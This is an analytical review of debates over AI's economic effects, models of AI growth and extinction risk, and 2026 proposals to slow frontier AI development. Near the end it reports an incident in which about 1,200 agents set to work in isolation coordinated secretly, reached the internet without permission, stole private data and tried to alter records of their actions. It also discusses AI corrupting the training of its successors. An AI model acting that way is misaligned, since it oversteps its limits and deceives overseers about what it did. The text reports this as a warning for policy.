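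He considered two routes. On the demand side, people might spend a growing share of their income on goods that computers make cheaper, until the fastest-improving sectors dominated the economy. On the supply side, computers and software might replace workers so easily that output could grow with the stock of machines. Signs of the second route should include faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital.

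Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. For example, productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income was rising, as the supply-side route to a singularity requires, but so slowly that extrapolating the trend put the singularity around the end of the century or later. His data predate the current generation of AI, so his results are more useful as a description of conditions before it than as a forecast.

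The Stanford University economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give more recent figures in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They put capital's share of American income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80% around 2120. But Nordhaus's test can miss a growth explosion that has already begun. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, growth accelerates while capital's share stays at about 36%, because automation raises the share and cheaper machines lower it.

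### Jones and the weakest links

Jones, whose equation underlies the software feedback-loop model, expects AI to be transformative but thinks the slowest parts of production will delay most of the gains. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one to invert.

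Suppose a job takes ten days and its steps follow one another. If AI makes nine days' work instant and leaves the last day's work unchanged, the job takes one day and runs ten times as fast. If AI makes only half the work instant, the job takes five days and runs twice as fast. These speedups are upper limits, because a better AI can't shorten a step that is already instant.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply this reasoning to programming, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, install it and take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work, so making it instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1.5. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI sped up progress there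 by a factor of about 1.7, which requires AI to have sped up at least 41% of the process. Although research differs from ordinary software engineering, AI has apparently sped up more of the work at Anthropic than writing and debugging code.

Jones and Tonetti extend the idea to a whole economy. Their result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution introduced earlier, which here measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI could do a set of tasks in unlimited quantity, total output would be multiplied by

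(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks now account for. The formula holds for σ below 1, when every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Share of GDP that AI automates | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (their figure for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
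| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ at 0.3, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. The middle column matches the ten-day job. The last column shows how strongly the results depend on σ, which nobody can measure for an economy full of capable AI.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated tasks stay idle. Suppose instead that all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. If capital, cognitive labour and other labour each start with a third of GDP, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. In practice, the need to retrain workers would make the gain smaller and slower.

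### Growth in the simulations

In the full model, AI helps to produce ideas as well as goods, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of values. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate for American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth then reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth.

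In the second, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, with an advantage of 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The American economy does not seem to be on this path so far, since in the summer of 2026 Jones still described its growth as stable at about 2% a year over 150 years.

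The historical rate is less certain than its precision suggests. To calculate it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks businesses had automated each year since 1950, and they got the numbers by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". If businesses automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

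Other economists reach modest results by different methods. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first figure comes to less than 1% and the second to about 7%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Jones's essay, in which he grants that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

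AI could cause harm quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that breaking a single link can be enough to break a chain. Someone who misused a powerful AI to attack the financial system would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt.

### Workers that companies can copy

The opposing case starts from the fact that people are the one major input that investment can't quickly increase. If capital earns a third of income, a standard production function implies that doubling an economy's machines but not its workers raises output by only 26%, while doubling both doubles output. Human labour grows by perhaps 1% a year, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. An AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because a company could buy more labour the way it buys machines.

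Suppose, using invented figures, that the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000 and the worker earns $50,000 a year after electricity and repairs. If its owner spends half the earnings on more hardware, the AI workforce grows by 50% a year. Wages for such work would eventually fall and slow the expansion, but if AI could do every task, including building the hardware, a shortage of human labour would not limit growth.

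Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed the economic theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020). They found that possible outcomes range from slightly faster growth to a mathematical singularity, depending mainly on which tasks AI can take over and how well it substitutes for people in them. Investment in research speeds up growth further, as in Roodman's model.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but the questions they left open included regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They concluded that roughly tenfold faster growth was plausible if AI could substitute broadly for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

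The two camps agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if AI and robots take over every task, and the explosive-growth papers include the caveat that an essential task that still needs humans would eventually limit output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The practical question is how many tasks will be hard to automate, and for how long.

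Weak links limit an economy's eventual output more than its speed of growth. According to the table, automating 95% of the economy multiplies output by 20 if σ is 0.5. That adds about 6% a year to growth if it takes 50 years, and about 16% a year if it takes 20, which is far more than any large economy has sustained. Even with σ at 0.3, the 20-year version adds over 6% a year. Jones and Tonetti's slow results therefore come as much from their assumption that automation proceeds at historical speed as from weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects that assumption and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones considers. The post doesn't show that it will, but it is right to focus on that assumption.

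### What adoption and growth data can settle

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying an AI product and reorganising work around it. Enthusiasts call ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months the fastest adoption in history. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it apparently took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who consulted AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

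Hours of use measure adoption better than the number of users does. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give figures from before coding agents spread. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by 3.5% at most. By August 2026, as reported earlier, agents at OpenAI were working three times as many hours as the company's researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that OpenAI is far from a typical employer, but its example shows that adoption need not take decades when users understand the technology and face few outside rules.

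Both sides treat job counts as stronger evidence than they are. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted, about ten years ago, that the job would be nearly extinct within five years. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into layoffs of software engineers that companies attributed to AI, and found that every company was under financial pressure. These examples are evidence against the claim that jobs vanish as soon as AI reaches some level of skill. But they are weak evidence about economic growth, since output per worker could rise sharply while the number of workers stayed the same.

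Economic growth is the obvious way to test the two views, but it will distinguish them only very late. World output is growing at about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate usually called explosive, and both camps would expect this before AI can do most work. In Jones and Tonetti's slower set of simulations, a future in which growth explodes looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which human work limits growth forever. *AI 2027* also forecast that the acceleration inside AI companies would come well before the one in the wider economy.

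Other observations could distinguish between the views sooner. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, each kind of work that AI makes cheap should take a shrinking share of total spending, as has happened with many products of automation. If they are good substitutes, its share should grow as its price falls. AI companies' revenue has risen quickly while the price of a given level of performance has collapsed. This looks like good substitution, but customers also keep finding new tasks for AI, which would raise revenue under either view. A single job that AI has done well for several years, such as translation, would provide a clearer test.

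The return on AI hardware is another sign to watch. If companies can copy workers without meeting a bottleneck, an extra data centre should stay nearly as profitable even after the number of data centres has grown tenfold. If weak links limit production, its profitability should fall, while wages rise in the jobs that still need people. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast would look doubtful if firms outside the AI industry began handing whole departments over to AI within a year or two of a new model's release.

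### Predictions that have done badly, and the replies

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, already provides evidence against the second claim. In its experiment, people took a quiz, with a bonus for right answers, while chatting with either an AI system or a person whom the researchers paid to persuade them. The AI was more successful at steering them towards wrong answers, which cost them money. The human persuaders were not trained specialists, so the result does not refute the claim, but AI systems have improved greatly since.

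Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement also looks wrong now, at least in the weaker sense of AI that helps to build AI. A little over a year later, METR attributed most of the doubled pace at Anthropic to AI. The judgement still holds in the stronger sense. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarises an August 2026 test of research agents: "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

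Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. Internet access spread slowly, as prices fell, whereas a new AI capability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and each of them has to decide immediately whether to use it.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known reply. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement and is surprised that they barely discuss it. He also disputes the two predictions. He argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think that human performance is close to the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on training and tools than on biology, and that people will have AI among their tools. That answer holds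 only as long as a person adds something to the AI's work. In chess, which they cite as a task where AI far surpasses people, human advisers stopped being much help to the best programs long ago.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that growth can look ordinary for a long time before it explodes, but it doesn't establish that AI is following that pattern.

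The record so far partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between AI's capabilities and its effects. They call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. His mistakes show that social effects are hard to predict, and this difficulty also applies to the forecast that they will take decades.

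## Promises of abundance and attention to risk

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits of AI to arrive over decades, but the heads of several AI companies promise them within years. If AI will soon cure most diseases, any delay for the sake of safety means more people will die of them. Critics fear that readers who accept this argument will pay less attention to what could go wrong.

### What the essays promise

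Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the most detailed of these essays in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the article of the same name quoted earlier about Kurzweil) describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those five to ten years. The results would include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

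He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so he thinks a large supply of talent could make them ten times as frequent. He doubts that AI could make them a hundred times as frequent, because some experiments must be done in sequence and cells and animals grow at their own speed.

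Amodei is less confident about anything that depends on institutions. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". He says that such growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years, but it would take about ten. At 20% a year, the region's $2,000 a head would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,000, close to China's level, after ten.

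Altman (2025) gave more dates and fewer reasons in a short blog post, "The Gentle Singularity". He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and that robots that can do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. This year's mathematical results support the first prediction. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and says people could then in theory have anything else, given good governance, which he mentions only in brackets and doesn't explain. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich quickly enough to consider new policies in response.

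Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made shorter and looser promises. Axios reports that he has argued since January 2026 that the singularity is already here. On a podcast that month, he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement because savings wouldn't matter in ten or twenty years. At the 2024 Abundance Summit, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, but said the probable good outcome outweighed that risk.

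### How a promise can shift attention

Proponents of AI can turn its promised benefits into an argument against caution most directly by counting the people who will die before those benefits arrive. Kurzweil argues that delay prolongs suffering. Altman made a similar appeal in September 2025, when he called for far more computing power. He wrote that with ten gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that nobody would want to choose between them, "so let's go build". He did not mention that safety might be a reason to build more slowly.

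A writer can also present the outcome as inevitable. Altman's post opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. If that is true, there is little point in debating whether to continue. Amodei started from a similar premise, that market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he said. But he thought people's choices could greatly change the risks, so he planned to keep talking mostly about risks. He also worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology.

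Writers may also present risk as a stage on the way to abundance. Altman suggests solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The order is sensible, but he doesn't discuss what should happen if the alignment work fails or takes decades. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects that Altman tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

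Amodei's next long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", is largely a warning, although its title uses a similar metaphor, since most adolescents grow up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to January. Quartz quotes Amodei as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power AI will bring.

### Bostrom's calculation

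In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) turns the delay argument into a model. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of the about 170,000 deaths that occur each day.

In his simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

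(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The table applies the same formula to smaller medical gains and to a better quality of life. It shows the highest risk at which launching now still beats never launching.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 120 (roughly Amodei's lifespan of 150) | 67% | 83% |
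| 60 | 33% | 67% |

The 97% therefore depends on a medical advance much larger than the one Amodei predicts, and on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as one next year. If people discount later years by 3% a year, a rate that Bostrom also considers, the figure falls to about 44%.

Few advocates of caution want to wait for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long to delay if safety research reduces the risk over time. He finds that the best delay is usually zero or a few years. It is short if research removes the danger quickly, or if it achieves so little that waiting is useless. He often favours moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

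His assumption of a constant risk of death exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To leave people 40 years on average, a constant risk has to be 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay has to reduce it to 18% to be worthwhile with the 2.5% figure, but only to 19.5% with the 0.75% figure.

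The answer changes even more if future generations count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, for whom extinction and death from old age are similar losses. In 2003 he included everyone who might ever live, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument also assumes that developing the cures requires the dangerous systems. Amodei's own example of AI's value to biology is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do much else. The more such narrow programs achieve, the fewer people would die because of a delay to superintelligence.

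Bostrom told readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left out important factors. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view. A commenter there expected people to quote the paper anyway as vague support for developing AI faster. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads both the paper and a recent essay by Amodei as arguments for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

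### Jones's calculation

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, includes wealth as well as survival. He asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his main example AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

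The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. The last column of the table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for unlimited consumption.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction | Largest risk for unlimited consumption |
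|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% | 8% |

When γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but when γ is 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth a risk above one in seven. Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, so they could defend any row. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side would be 5, and society shouldn't start at all.

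Longer life affects the result far more than greater wealth does. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the 14% in the second row would rise to 57%. The case for developing AI quickly therefore rests mostly on medical cures, and anyone who doubts that AI would deliver them quickly has little reason to accept a large risk for greater wealth.

In Jones's main model, society cannot make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) adds that possibility in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal for some settings.

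### Experiments on framing

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of catastrophe draws concern away from the harm AI does now. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate effects on society or potential benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more.

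This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds. It doesn't show what happens in a newspaper or a parliament, where one subject can displace another for lack of space or time even if nobody's opinion changes.

The headlines about benefits seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing promises of abundance, but they are much weaker than a promise from the head of an AI company to cure most diseases within ten years. A proper test would show people such a promise, then ask how much risk they would accept and whether they would support a delay. Without such a test, the claim that these essays make readers careless is plausible but unsupported.

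### Who gains from promise and alarm

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that hopes of an AI utopia and fears of extinction have a common source. They trace the goal of building AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they say have roots in eugenics. They argue that both the hopes and the fears justify giving money and power to the people who say they can build AGI safely, while exploited workers and the victims of faulty systems get less attention. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build narrow systems that have defined purposes and that others can test.

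Other critics focus on particular companies. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), a column in Ars Technica, says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. Even a newsletter that favours rapid growth calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*.

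Warnings attract the same suspicion, because a slower race would benefit whichever company is ahead, and a warning that a product could threaten humanity also advertises its power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the documents needed for the sale, and xAI has raised $20 billion.

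One reply is that many of the people who warn about AI don't sell it. A planned share sale can't explain the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known examples. The origins of an idea also don't determine whether it is true. A company's motives are a good reason to discount its unsupported claims, but not to discount events that outsiders can investigate, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

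The charge of hype also fits some statements better than others. A company loses nothing by telling investors and customers that abundance is close, but it may lose a great deal by letting outside inspectors watch it work. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue to act on its principles, but giving inspectors real access would be more convincing evidence than his word.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

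By mid-2026, several of the people who had promised abundance were asking for more time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

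According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, the letter's signatories ask only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They argue that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Such a limit would restrain an intelligence explosion, but cures would still arrive no later than they would at today's rate of progress.

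In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and delay mattered to him personally because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He came to favor a slower pace because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

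He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and check that each side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might fail. He now believes that "an extra year or two" of work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the delay is justified even by Bostrom's method. Using the higher figure for deaths, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 16% to be justified.

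Altman agreed to the first step and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China condemned the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China's objection has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

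In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejects a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build AI. This is a fair criticism of any model that, like Jones's, treats the risk as given.

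In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei again opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that careful work will make the risks very small. Amodei's case against a pause depends on that assertion, because if careful work is not enough, slowing down a little may only postpone disaster.

### Three risks and three priorities

Chan and colleagues also begin with the possible benefits, which an intelligence explosion could bring years or decades sooner, but they mostly discuss three risks. The first is that AI's abilities could grow faster than society can respond. For example, models able to help design biological weapons might arrive before developers have adequate safeguards.

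The second is a loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems, and they lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful aims could then corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as an early warning. OpenAI had told roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, stole private information and tried to alter the records of their actions.

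The third risk is that an intelligence explosion removes the checks on power. A country might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, leaders who could automate the work of government would need fewer people to cooperate with them.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all this is uncertain. AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society time to adapt. It could also speed up safety research. If many countries and companies obtained similar systems, perhaps none would gain a decisive advantage.

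Their first priority is for governments to find out what is happening inside the companies. They suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI does, what incidents occur, and the spending figures that Cunningham and colleagues also ask for. Governments could also place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

The second priority is the ability to steer or slow an intelligence explosion. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, prepare to pause particular research in data centres, and develop ways to verify international agreements. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delaying progress also has drawbacks.

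The third is to prepare for the effects, with emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all these measures now and activate them as evidence appears, because lawmaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. Such preparation need not delay any cure, so the lives lost to delay are a reason not to slow AI too early or for too long, but not a reason to avoid preparing to slow it.
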